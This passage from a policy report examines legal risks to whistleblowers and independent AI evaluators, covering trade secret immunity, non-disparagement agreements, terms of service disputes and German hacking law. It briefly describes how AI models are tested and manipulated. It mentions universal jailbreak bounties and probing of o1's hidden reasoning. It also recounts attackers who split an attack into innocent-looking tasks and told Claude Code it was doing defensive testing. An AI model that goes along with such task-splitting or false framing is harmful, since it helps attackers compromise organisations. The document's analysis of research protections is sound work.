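Shultz and Cheung both saw that Theranos's testing device, the Edison, was unreliable. Shultz found that it gave different results when he retested the same blood, and that colleagues discarded outlying readings. In one study of a syphilis test, the device detected 65 per cent of positive samples on the first run and 80 per cent on the second, but the company reported 95 per cent. Cheung watched the device fail quality checks in the laboratory that handled patients' samples. Theranos also ran many of its tests on ordinary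 commercial machines.

Shultz used an alias to ask New York State's health department whether the company's way of checking its accuracy was legal, and an official replied that it sounded like cheating. He then complained to Holmes, got a scornful reply from her deputy, Ramesh Balwani, and resigned. Cheung resigned at about the same time. In 2015 both spoke confidentially to John Carreyrou, a reporter at the *Wall Street Journal*.

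Theranos worked out that Shultz was a source. When he visited his grandfather to talk about it, two of the company's lawyers were waiting upstairs with legal papers and a letter accusing him of leaking trade secrets. Over the following months they pressed him to sign a statement and help identify Carreyrou's other sources. He refused. The company never sued him, but his parents spent more than $400,000 on lawyers, and he and his grandfather hardly spoke. Cheung received a letter threatening a lawsuit for disclosing trade secrets. It was addressed to a temporary home almost nobody knew about, so she concluded that someone was following her.

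In September 2015 Cheung wrote to the federal agency that regulates clinical laboratories. The agency's inspectors found practices at Theranos's laboratory that put patients in immediate jeopardy, and in 2016 the agency revoked the laboratory's licence. Theranos voided two years of results from its Edison device and closed in 2018. Juries convicted Holmes and Balwani of fraud in 2022, and they received prison sentences of about 11 and 13 years.

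Some of what Theranos wanted to protect, such as the design of the Edison, may well have been a real trade secret. The failed quality checks were much less likely to qualify. The threats worked the same way for both, because Shultz could not have proved the difference without the lawsuit he was trying to avoid.

### The 2016 immunity, element by element

When Congress passed the DTSA, it included a whistleblower immunity, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), that protects individuals from criminal and civil liability under federal or state trade secret law for certain disclosures. The main route to immunity depends on both who receives the secret and why the individual disclosed it.

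The individual must disclose the secret "in confidence" to a federal, state or local official, directly or indirectly, or to an attorney. An employee can therefore show documents to a lawyer before deciding whether to report anything. The wording does not cover disclosures to journalists, customers, researchers at other organisations or foreign officials, such as those at the European Union's AI Office or Britain's AI Security Institute. Testimony at a public hearing would be hard to describe as confidential.

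The immunity covers only disclosures made "solely" to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The suspicion can turn out to be wrong, but there must be a law that the company might have broken. Suppose an engineer believes that a model her company is about to release could help someone make a biological weapon. If no statute forbids the release, the immunity does not protect her for reporting it. Whether the frontier AI laws of 2025 and 2026 forbid such a release depends on their wording.

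A second route is to disclose the secret in a court document filed under seal, which the public cannot read. An employee who sues over retaliation can also give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case on similar terms.

These protections do little for outside evaluators. The immunity covers an individual evaluator who reports a suspected crime to an official, but it does not cover publishing findings about how a product behaves, which is mostly what evaluators do. It also protects only "an individual", which probably excludes the institute that employs the evaluator.

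The immunity covers only trade secret claims, so a company can still allege hacking, breach of contract or conversion (the wrongful taking of property). According to the official text on govinfo, it also does not excuse "the unlawful access of material by unauthorized means". Employers must mention the immunity in any new confidentiality agreement with an employee or contractor. An employer that doesn't can still sue, but cannot recover the extra damages or its legal fees from that person. IPWatchdog's *Seven Steps to Address Trade Secret Misappropriation by Whistleblowers* (2020) discusses a case in which a Michigan court held this.

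The immunity came too late for Shultz and Cheung. It would probably have covered Shultz's message to New York and Cheung's letter to the federal regulator, but it would not have covered their conversations with Carreyrou, which were what the company's lawyers were pursuing.

### When the protection takes effect

A court first applied the immunity in *Unum Group v. Loftus*. Timothy Loftus had worked for Unum, an insurer, since 1985. In September 2016, Unum's lawyers interviewed him in an internal investigation of its claims handling, and that week he carried several boxes of documents out of the office after hours. He gave them to his own lawyer, who told Unum that the documents might be evidence for government inquiries. Unum sued him in October.

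Judge Timothy Hillman refused to dismiss the case in December. He treated the immunity as an affirmative defence and found no facts to support or refute it, since Loftus had not filed a whistleblower claim and nobody had established what was in the boxes. He ordered Loftus and his lawyer to hand the documents to the court, destroy all copies and give nothing to third parties without permission. PacerMonitor's docket for *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016) shows that the case closed in February 2017.

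Peter Menell, a law professor at Berkeley, criticized the ruling in *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). He argued that Congress chose the word "immunity" to spare whistleblowers the cost of a lawsuit, and that most of them consult a lawyer before any case exists. In his view, once an employee swears that the documents went only to a lawyer or official for a permitted purpose, the company should have to produce concrete evidence to the contrary.

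Hillman had some reason for caution, because many of the documents contained policyholders' personal information and Unum could not tell where they might end up. Keeping a set at the court also preserved the evidence. But the ban on giving documents to third parties apparently included the government, even though Congress wanted to protect disclosures to it. He could have allowed those disclosures and restricted all others.

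Later judges have mostly asked whether the initial filings in a case show that the immunity applies. The table draws on *Defend Trade Secrets Act First Claim Tossed Based on Whistleblower Immunity* (2018), Mondaq's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Update Court Addresses Immunity Defense*, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio's opinion in *FirstEnergy Corp. et al v. Pircio* (2021).

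| Case | What the employee took, and who received it | Did the immunity end the trade secret claim early? |
|---|---|---|
| *Christian v. Lannett* (2018) | More than 22,000 pages, which her lawyers produced in her discrimination suit | Yes; a court order had required the disclosure |
| *1-800 Remodel v. Bodor* (2018) | Dozens of documents sent to her own email; she also complained to a state agency | No; it was unclear whether her complaints were confidential |
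| *Argos v. Young* | Company documents, given to the lawyer who filed his whistleblower suit | No; the company alleged that much of the material was unrelated to the suit |
| *Garcia v. Vertical Screen* (2020) | Documents sent to his own email | No; nothing yet showed that a lawyer had received them, or why he took them |
| *FirstEnergy v. Pircio* (2021) | 57 files, given to his lawyer, who passed them to the Securities and Exchange Commission | Yes; the companies' own complaint showed where the files went |

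Michael Pircio's case is the most encouraging of these for auditors, because he worked for an outside firm, Clearsulting, that tested controls at the energy company FirstEnergy. He downloaded the files after hearing of a bribery scandal involving a former FirstEnergy subsidiary. The companies said he had already lost his job by then and had opened documents unrelated to his work. They also suggested his motives were mixed.

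Judge J. Philip Calabrese mostly rejected these arguments. He held that speculation about motives was not enough to show that the disclosure failed the "solely" requirement when nobody alleged that the files had gone to anyone except the lawyer and the government. He also held that exceeding one's permission to open files is not an "improper means" under the statute, because otherwise a whistleblower could be immune for disclosing a document but liable for obtaining it. He barred the contract claim as far as it concerned protected disclosures, partly because Pircio's employment agreement had incorporated the immunity. The duty to mention the immunity in contracts may therefore help employees more than the penalty for ignoring it suggests.

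But Calabrese agreed with Hillman that the immunity is an affirmative defence. Pircio won early because the companies had attached his lawyer's letter to their complaint, and a more careful plaintiff might leave such a letter out. Calabrese also left the companies free to bring their remaining claims in state court.

The statute could support stronger protection than judges have given. Besides granting immunity, it provides that the chapter "does not prohibit" a disclosure that meets the conditions, which suggests that such a disclosure is not an offence at all. Until an appeals court adopts that reading, an employee is safest if she copies only what bears on the suspected violation, gives it only to a lawyer, and has the lawyer confirm this in writing.

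### The European exception

Article 5 of the EU directive covers much more. A court must dismiss a trade secret claim if the defendant acted to exercise freedom of expression, including media freedom, or to reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" in order to protect the general public interest. Other exceptions cover workers who inform their representatives and anyone protecting a legitimate interest recognised by law.

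The directive protects acquiring and using a secret as well as disclosing it, and doesn't limit who may receive it. Shultz would have had a good argument that it covered his talking to Carreyrou, and an evaluation institute could rely on it too. The directive's introduction allows judges to make an exception for someone who had every reason to believe in good faith that they met the criteria, and calls for measures against companies that bring unfounded claims to intimidate people.

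The exception is also less certain because judges have to decide what served the public interest, whereas an American who gives a document to a lawyer knows fairly well which conditions apply. If a company discovers that its model is dangerous but has done nothing wrong, an employee who discloses the danger would have to rely on freedom of expression or a legitimate interest. The definition of a secret is also broad, since the introduction recognises commercial value where disclosure would harm a company's business or financial interests. An embarrassing safety incident fits this definition more easily than the American one.

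National rules also differ. Dubey (2026), in *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union*, notes that the directive leaves criminal law to each country and lets countries protect secrets more strongly, within limits. The directive also required the European Commission to evaluate, by June 9, 2026, how the system was working.

### Agreements at AI companies

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made the promise. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused, although he estimated that his equity made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

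Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had not known about the equity provision and the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within days, OpenAI told former employees it would not do so and released most of them from the non-disparagement terms. Kokotajlo kept his stake. The threat could have silenced people for years even if OpenAI never carried it out, and outsiders could not tell who had signed because the agreement itself was secret.

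Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter that June calling for a "right to warn". They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections concern illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. The DTSA immunity has the same gap. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms that cover criticism about risk, and to create a way to report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They accepted that companies should be able to protect trade secrets, and wanted employees to be free to disclose confidential information about risks publicly only if other channels had failed.

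In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. They said that the company's agreements required employees to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any reward for reporting. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures. An SEC rule prohibits anyone from impeding reports of possible securities violations, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to privately held companies, and in 2023 the SEC fined one, Monolith Resources, $225,000 over a similar waiver of rewards. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI. The rule would help only someone whose concern involves securities law,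 for example because the company misled investors about safety.

Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its past agreements, like OpenAI's, had included non-disparagement clauses, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

In two later disputes, the DTSA immunity would not have helped either person, since both had spoken publicly and neither company needed a trade secret claim. In February 2025 Benjamin De Kraker, an engineer at xAI, said he had resigned after the company told him to delete a post ranking its unreleased Grok 3 below some OpenAI models. He said xAI considered the post a disclosure of confidential information. In March 2025 Meta obtained an emergency order from a private arbitrator requiring Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who had published a critical memoir, to stop promoting the book. The arbitrator based the order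 on a non-disparagement clause in her 2017 severance agreement and did not decide whether the book was accurate. Wynn-Williams testified to a Senate subcommittee the following month.

Outside evaluators sign agreements too, often in exchange for access to a model before its release. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. There is no evidence that they removed anything important, but readers can't check this, and an evaluator who wants early access to the next model has a reason not to dispute a company's edits.

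### What companies need to keep secret

The best argument for secrecy at AI companies is the need to protect model weights. Someone who copies the weights of a frontier model gets the result of an enormous investment and can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The developer cannot then monitor the users, close their accounts or get the file back. In 2024, Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, identified 38 ways to attack the security of model weights, several of which involve insiders.

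Sharing with researchers has also led to a leak. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its first LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted them online. Meta later released newer models openly, so the leak probably did little damage, but a leak of a model that is good at hacking could do much more.

Theft by employees is also a real danger. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade secret theft. He had uploaded more than a thousand confidential files about Google's AI computing systems to a personal account while secretly working with technology companies in China. An employee copying files to a personal account looks much the same to a security team whether he is Ding or the plaintiff in *Garcia*, and the company may have to act before it can tell the difference.

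Companies can also reasonably argue that some safety findings are dangerous in themselves, such as a prompt that reliably produces instructions for a weapon. Staff may also write less candid incident reports if they expect the press to publish them. These are good reasons to control who receives the details and when, but weaker reasons to keep a regulator from learning that an incident took place, and they do not justify banning criticism. For example, when OpenAI released its former employees from their non-disparagement terms in 2024, it kept their duty to protect confidential information.

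## Terms of service: from social media audits to AI model testing

An evaluator who never signs a confidentiality agreement still enters a contract when she opens an account and accepts the terms of service. Those terms can forbid automated data collection, invented identities, attempts to get past safeguards, or testing of any kind. The company sets these rules without a legislature's vote and can usually change them at short notice.

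### What a contract can do that a statute does not

Breaking a website's terms is a breach of contract, though probably not a crime under the CFAA. The company has to show that the user agreed to the terms and broke them, and it usually has to show a loss before a court will award compensation. It doesn't have to prove that the user meant harm, and a public-spirited motive is no defence.

A company can also act without going to court, because most terms let it close the account of anyone it believes has broken them. A banned user has little recourse. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban* reports that the Ninth Circuit recently rejected a Canadian news site's contract claim over its cancelled Facebook account. The court relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online services from many claims over the content they publish or remove.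 Section 230 would less clearly protect an AI developer that closed a chatbot account, because the chatbot's answers are arguably the developer's own content, but the developer could still point to its terms.

Unlike statutes, contracts bind only people who agreed to them. In January 2024 a federal judge in California ruled against Meta in a scraping dispute because its terms did not forbid collecting public pages while logged out. People who test AI models can seldom use that argument. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) notes that prominent models require accounts and that their answers, unlike most social media posts, are not public.

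The law also limits how far a contract can stop people from publishing. In 2003 a New York court ruled against a software company whose licence banned reviews of its products without its consent. The federal Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids clauses in standard-form contracts that stop individuals from publishing reviews or performance assessments. The Act has exceptions, including one for trade secrets, and it does not appear to stop companies from banning the testing itself.

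### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, computer scientists at New York University, built Ad Observer with their colleagues to study how political advertisers used Facebook. Volunteers who installed the browser extension shared limited, anonymous information about the political ads Facebook showed them. Reporters in several states used the resulting public website, the Ad Observatory, to write about the 2020 election, according to the Knight Institute (2021), which represented the two researchers.

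Facebook told the team in the summer of 2020, before the launch, that the extension would violate its terms. In October, two weeks before the presidential election, it sent a cease-and-desist letter demanding that the researchers stop using the tool and take down their earlier results. It set a deadline of November 30, but they did not comply. Eight months later, in August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of Edelson, McCoy and an engineer on the project, hours after Edelson told the company that they were studying disinformation about the January 6 attack on the US Capitol.

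The extension ran in the volunteers' own browsers, so the ban did not disable it. But the researchers lost access to Facebook's official research tools, which they used for other projects. They said more than two dozen researchers and journalists had depended on that access too.

Facebook defended itself on privacy grounds. In *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy*, Clark (2021) wrote for the company that the extension evaded Facebook's detection systems and collected usernames, links to profiles and information about why a user was seeing an advertisement. He said that some of this data was not public and some concerned people who had never installed the extension. He also said that the team had declined Facebook's offer of data on how advertisers targeted people during the 2020 election, which it would have provided through a platform designed to protect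 privacy.

Facebook had reason not to take a researcher's word for what an extension collects. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an academic used a personality quiz to collect data on tens of millions of people, most of whom had never taken the quiz, and passed the data to a political consultancy.

The argument was weaker on the facts of this case. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the researchers replied that they avoided collecting names, user ID numbers and friend lists, and that thousands of volunteers had willingly installed the extension. Facebook told the news site Protocol that the non-consenting users it meant were advertisers, whose names appear on the advertisements they pay for. The data Facebook offered instead covered a single election, so researchers could not have used it to see what was happening on the platform in 2021, and Facebook would have chosen what to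 include.

Clark also wrote that Facebook had acted "in line with our privacy program under the FTC Order", referring to a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that followed Cambridge Analytica. Two days after the ban, Samuel Levine, the acting head of the agency's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order did not bar exceptions for "good-faith research in the public interest". He hoped the company was not using privacy as a pretext, but acknowledged that it had since corrected its claim. A Facebook spokesman had told *Wired* that the order was not a reason for disabling the accounts, according to Verdict.

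Levine's letter embarrassed Facebook but did not require it to restore the accounts, and he wrote that the agency does not resolve individual disputes. In 2018, the Knight Institute had asked Facebook to add an exception for public-interest research to its terms, and more than 200 researchers had backed the request in 2019. Facebook could have used the intervening years to decide which privacy precautions it would accept.

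### X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate

Facebook never sued Edelson and McCoy, but X Corp., which owns the social network formerly called Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH). The non-profit had reported on hate speech and misinformation after Elon Musk bought Twitter. X said the reports had led advertisers to pause their spending, costing it at least tens of millions of dollars.

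In its 2023 complaint, X alleged that CCDH had broken the ban on scraping in X's terms by using Twitter's own search tool to collect 9,615 public posts by ten users. X also brought a CFAA claim and accused CCDH of interfering with its contract with Brandwatch, an analytics company from whose service CCDH had obtained other data. X did not allege defamation, which would have required it to show that CCDH had published something false and, almost certainly, that CCDH had known it was false or had been reckless about the truth.

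In March 2024 Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the whole case. The CFAA claim failed because X had shown no technical harm. He struck the other claims under California's law against "strategic lawsuits against public participation", or SLAPPs, suits meant to punish or silence speech. The defendant must first show that a claim arises from speech, or conduct furthering speech, on a public issue. The plaintiff must then show that it will probably win. If it can't, the judge strikes the claim and the plaintiff normally pays the defendant's legal fees.

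Breyer held that gathering the posts was newsgathering, even if the method was improper, so CCDH met the first test. X failed the second because of the loss it claimed. Breyer found that when CCDH accepted the terms in 2019, it could not have foreseen that collecting a few thousand public posts would cost Twitter large sums in advertising. He also did not believe that such a small search had required dozens of hours of staff time to repair anything. He concluded that X had sued to punish CCDH for criticising it. Fortune (2024) reports that CCDH's lawyers had argued that X would probably have dropped the matter if the group had collected the data and then thrown it away.

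Eric Goldman, in *Court Says Twitter Misused Litigation to Punish Defendants for Their Speech*, welcomes the result but doubts some of the reasoning. He argues that a person who breaks a contract may be responsible for harm that arises only because circumstances changed after signing. He suspects that another judge might decide differently on other facts. On appeal, X says the judge turned a plain contract claim into a defamation claim X never made (MLex's *X Corp. moves to revive data-scraping case* (2024)), and that CCDH was engaged in activism, not newsgathering (MediaPost's *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers*).

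The Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* page records that the Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on September 30, 2026 and has not yet decided it. The judges seemed sceptical of X. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that one questioned the contract damages and another doubted that non-profits could be liable for publishing true information.

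Even if CCDH wins, the next defendant may find the same defence harder to use. In October 2025, as Haynes Boone's *Ninth Circuit Eliminates Right of Immediate Appeal* (2025) explains, the Ninth Circuit ruled that a defendant whose anti-SLAPP motion fails can no longer appeal immediately and must first fight the rest of the case. Companies can also rewrite their contracts, as X did in November 2024 when it changed its terms to send most disputes to courts in Texas, where federal judges do not apply that state's anti-SLAPP law. The new terms also set a fixed charge of $15,000 for every million posts that someone views or collects in a day beyond the permitted number, so X would not have to prove its loss. CCDH's search was far too small to trigger that charge, but a university studying the whole platform could easily exceed the limit.

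The suit probably deterred other people, though it is hard to say how many. Reuters reported in November 2023 that researchers had cancelled, suspended or changed more than 100 studies of X. Many feared a lawsuit, but X had also ended free access to its data that year, which would have stopped some of the studies anyway.

Breyer's reasoning would help someone who tests a chatbot in California, at least on a small scale. A few hundred prompts cause no obvious damage, and the tester may have paid for them. The developer's real loss would come from the published findings, and Breyer did not let X recover that kind of loss through a contract claim. But the developer could end the project without suing.

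### AI developers' terms in 2024

In March 2024, Longpre and 22 co-authors compared the policies of seven AI companies. They found that terms of service generally prohibited the methods researchers use to find flaws, including jailbreak prompts. The table shows part of their comparison as of early 2024. Most of the models it lists have since been replaced.

| Company and model | Researcher access programme | Legal safe harbour | Gave reasons for enforcement | Appeals process |
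|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Yes | Partial: security and some academic safety research | No | Yes |
| Google, Gemini | No | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic, Claude 2 | Yes | Partial | No | No |
| Inflection, Inflection-1 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta, Llama 2 | Yes | Partial: security only, at Meta's discretion | No | No |
| Midjourney, version 6 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere, Command | Yes | Yes | No | No |

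OpenAI added the part about academic safety research after reading an early draft of the paper. Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so their promises give little reassurance to researchers whose findings will annoy them.

Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney had suspended the most. To protect the researchers, the team withheld most details, except in the case of co-author Reid Southen, the artist Midjourney had banned. Outsiders therefore can't check whether each of the other suspensions was unreasonable. The team noted that repeated suspensions without refunds soon cost hundreds of dollars, and that blanket bans on payment cards and email addresses made it hard to start again.

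The paper also describes how fear of suspension changes what people study. Some researchers chose milder attacks over more dangerous ones, or tested text when images would have been more revealing. Many worked on Meta's Llama models because they could run them on their own machines without risking suspension. These observations come from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, and the paper acknowledges that the sample is skewed because it leaves out anyone who was deterred from the start. The paper also says that OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly.

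Lawsuits were a more distant worry, but companies did hint at them. Midjourney warned in its terms that if users infringed copyright and cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". In February 2024 OpenAI told a court that the *New York Times* had paid someone to "hack" OpenAI's products, using prompts that broke its terms, to get evidence for the newspaper's copyright suit. OpenAI was defending itself and did not sue over the prompts, but its claim showed evaluators how a developer might describe their work in court.

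### Legal and technical safe harbours

The paper proposed that companies make two voluntary promises. Both would cover research into any behaviour the company's usage policy forbids, so a study of racist output would qualify, as would a study of stolen passwords. More than 350 people eventually signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue. In the suggested wording, the company agrees not to threaten or bring legal action against good-faith researchers who follow its disclosure rules. It treats their work as authorised under the CFAA, gives up any claim under Section 1201, and waives the parts of its terms that would forbid the research. If someone else sues a researcher, the company will make it known that the researcher acted in good faith.

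A technical safe harbour protects researchers' accounts. The company promises to make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers who follow the rules, to restore accounts it has wrongly suspended, and not to restrict research because the results may hurt its interests. A promise not to sue would not be enough, because a company can stop research without suing anyone, as Facebook did with much of the Ad Observatory's work.

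In return, researchers agree to test only the systems the policy covers, avoid disrupting the service or looking at other people's data, and report flaws promptly. They must then keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they come across someone's private data, they must stop, report it and delete their copies.

The harder problem is telling a researcher from an attacker before the research is finished. The paper offers two solutions. Universities or non-profits could vet researchers in advance, give them traceable access keys and take responsibility for any misuse. Or the company could suspend accounts as it does now but run a transparent appeals process, ideally with independent reviewers. Vetting gives more certainty but works badly if the company picks only friendly institutions to do it. Anyone can appeal, but only after a suspension has interrupted their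 work.

### What changed after 2024

Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) took their argument to policymakers that June in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*. They wrote that AI companies were implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who demonstrate safety flaws, and that Congress encouraged protections for security research but not yet for AI safety research.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers but shows users only a summary of that reasoning. Ars Technica reported that OpenAI emailed warnings to people who tried to make the model reveal the rest, and threatened to cut off their access. One recipient, Marco Figueroa, ran Mozilla's bug bounty programme for generative AI, which paid outsiders for reporting flaws. He complained that the warning hindered his safety research. OpenAI had a competitive reason to hide the reasoning, because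 rivals could train on it. But safety researchers would also look there for signs that a model is planning something it does not mention in its answer.

The main developers' terms in 2025 still restricted this kind of testing. OpenAI prohibited users from bypassing its safety measures or using outputs to develop competing models. Anthropic's usage policy banned jailbreak prompts intended to produce harmful output unless the company had authorised them beforehand. Google prohibited attempts to get around safety filters, but said it might make exceptions for educational or scientific purposes, among others. A researcher cannot count on such an exception when planning a study, because it helps her only if the company later agrees with her about the purpose.

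The companies did open more official routes for testing. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both ran bounties that paid up to $25,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, one that defeats a model's safeguards against a whole set of dangerous questions. Participants had to apply or be invited, and OpenAI's programme for biological risks put their prompts and findings under a non-disclosure agreement. Confidentiality is sensible for a prompt that gets a model to give instructions for making a pathogen. But a bounty is a weak substitute for independent evaluation, because the company chooses the question, the testers and what the public learns.

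Companies can also distinguish between safety testing and other uses when they want to. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying OpenAI staff had broken its terms. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluation, which it described as standard in the industry. That month the two companies published the results of tests they had run on each other's models, and each had relaxed some of its safeguards for the tests. An academic with no model to offer in exchange is in a weaker position to ask for similar access.

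Longpre and a larger group of co-authors returned to the problem in March 2025 with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They asked researchers to use standard flaw reports and follow clear rules of engagement. They asked developers to run disclosure programmes that include legal safe harbours and cover more than security. They also wanted a shared system for passing reports between companies, because a flaw in one model often exists in others. A researcher who tests whether a jailbreak prompt works on several companies' chatbots needs permission from each company, because one company's safe harbour covers only its own systems.

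A common text would make that easier. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which had supported the 2023 petition for a copyright exemption, announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Companies can adopt it to authorise and legally protect good-faith testing of their AI systems. It extends HackerOne's 2022 Gold Standard Safe Harbor, which covers traditional software, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. CyberScoop describes the new framework as including AI safety and unintended model behaviour, which the Justice Department's charging policy may not cover. HackerOne sells testing services, so it benefits if more companies invite testers, but this does not make the text less useful to researchers.

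The framework protects researchers only at companies that adopt it, so a researcher has to check each developer's policy. Under its general safe harbour, HackerOne excludes research done for extortion and asks researchers to seek clarification before doing anything borderline. If the two sides disagree about good faith, the safe harbour says they should look to common best practices in security research. This is an improvement on "sole discretion" because it gives the researcher an outside standard to cite. Evaluators who test for bias or dangerous advice may find less to cite, because they have had only a few years to develop such practices, while security researchers have had decades.

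### Misuse that looks like research

Developers have good reasons to enforce their terms, and some of the people they want to stop claim to be researchers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to attack about 30 organisations. The attackers split the work into innocent-looking tasks and told the model that it worked for a legitimate security company doing defensive tests. An exemption for anyone who described their work as testing would have covered these attackers.

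Traffic volume is no better a guide. Companies also want to prevent distillation, the training of one AI model on the outputs of another. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A serious bias audit would be far smaller, but it also needs thousands of systematically varied prompts and might use several accounts to see whether different users get different answers. An automated system that flags this pattern early could catch both audits and distillation.

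The risk of acting too late is a strong reason to let companies suspend accounts before they are certain of misuse, particularly if a prompt is close to producing instructions for a weapon. It is a much weaker reason to refuse an explanation afterwards, or to keep an account closed once the researcher has shown what she was doing. Some secrecy about detection is justified because a detailed explanation would help attackers evade it, but an independent reviewer could see the details without publishing them.

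### How a company's promise compares with a statute

A company can withdraw its promise not to sue. HackerOne's 2022 text covers research done while a company's programme is active, so a researcher halfway through a two-year study has no assurance that it will cover the second year. A court would probably not let the company sue over work she did in reliance on the promise before it ended, but she might need a lawyer to establish that.

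The promise also binds only the company, so a cloud provider whose servers the test affects or a user whose data the researcher sees can still sue, and prosecutors can still bring charges. The company's permission does help with the CFAA, and a written policy is good evidence of that permission. It helps much less where the output itself is illegal. Longpre and colleagues warn that generating certain images can be a crime in some places even for red-teaming, and recommend that governments provide a safe harbour for such red-teaming.

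The largest gap is among companies that never make the promise, and those with the most to hide have the least reason to make it. A statute would apply to them too. Some other countries have passed defences for security researchers that apply whether or not a company has made the promise.

But a statute that removes liability may still leave the researcher without an account, as Perlmutter noted when she recommended refusing the copyright exemption. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, losing the account can end the study. A technical safe harbour addresses this problem, though its value depends on who qualifies. A scheme that let universities vet researchers might have excluded Southen, an artist with no laboratory affiliation, and he would then have needed the appeal.

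## Countries that wrote protections for researchers into law

Belgium and Portugal have passed laws that protect security researchers, and British ministers have said they want one too. Germany has debated reform for years without passing it, and a case that ended there in 2025 shows what researchers still risk.

### The Modern Solution case

Under section 202a of Germany's Criminal Code, anyone who overcomes security to gain unauthorised access to "specially secured" data not intended for them can be imprisoned for up to three years. Since 2007 the offence has required only access, so a person can commit it without reading or copying anything. Neighbouring sections cover intercepting data, altering it, and making or distributing software meant for these offences.

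In 2021 a freelance programmer was investigating a software fault for a client. The software came from Modern Solution, a company that connected small online shops to large marketplaces such as Otto and Kaufland. Scherschel reports in *Federal Constitutional Court rejects appeal in Modern Solution case* that the program file contained an unencrypted database password, the same for every customer. Anyone could download the program at the time. The password opened a database holding the names, addresses and account details of about 700,000 shoppers.

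The programmer told the company, Modern Solution, and soon afterwards went public through a blogger who covered online retail. Scherschel writes in *Modern Solution* that the company had been uncooperative. It closed the hole and reported the programmer and the blogger to the police. The blogger's case went no further, but in October 2021 police searched the programmer's home and took all his work equipment. According to Scherschel, the company had accused the programmer of wanting to harm it because he was developing a competing product.

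The local court in Jülich refused to try the programmer because it thought the data had not been effectively protected. The regional court in Aachen overruled it in July 2023, holding that a password was enough protection and that this one "could only be retrieved after decompilation", which means converting a finished program back into something like its source code. At the trial in January 2024, the programmer said he had seen the password by opening the file in a text editor. Police had found traces of decompilation on his computers, but only from after the alleged offence.

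That dispute did not affect the outcome. The Jülich judge concluded that lawmakers had meant to criminalise hacking itself in 2007, and that protection counted if it was "not easy for everyone" to get around. The judge also rejected the argument that the data was intended for the programmer because Modern Solution had given his client the password. The court fined him 3,000 euros.

The Aachen court upheld his conviction in November 2024, and in July 2025 the higher regional court in Cologne found no legal error. He then complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that the trial had been unfair and that the conviction restricted his freedom to practise his profession. Three of its judges declined to hear the complaint in September 2025 and gave no reasons.

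American courts have not yet decided whether a password still counts as an access barrier once it has been published, though the Burke prosecution may require them to. German courts have in effect said that it does. Their position is easier to defend than many programmers think. The shoppers whose data was behind the password had not chosen it, and if weak protection did not count, a thief who stole their details would escape this offence because the company had been careless.

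But under this rule, a German researcher is safer the worse a company's security is, and she may learn that she has broken the law only after doing so. Also in 2021, the researcher Lilith Wittmann found that a campaign app of the Christian Democratic Union, a political party, exposed tens of thousands of records. *Raus aus der Grauzone* (Rudl, 2026) recounts that she gave the party time to fix the app before she published, and still faced a criminal complaint. Prosecutors closed her case because the data had no access protection.

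The Aachen judges said the programmer would not have been liable if he had stopped as soon as he saw other people's data, and that his screenshots settled the question of his liability. Stopping there is sensible advice, but it is hard to reconcile with an offence committed by access alone. The screenshots were also his evidence that the flaw existed, and a company that disputes a report will ask for evidence.

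### The reform that Germany drafted

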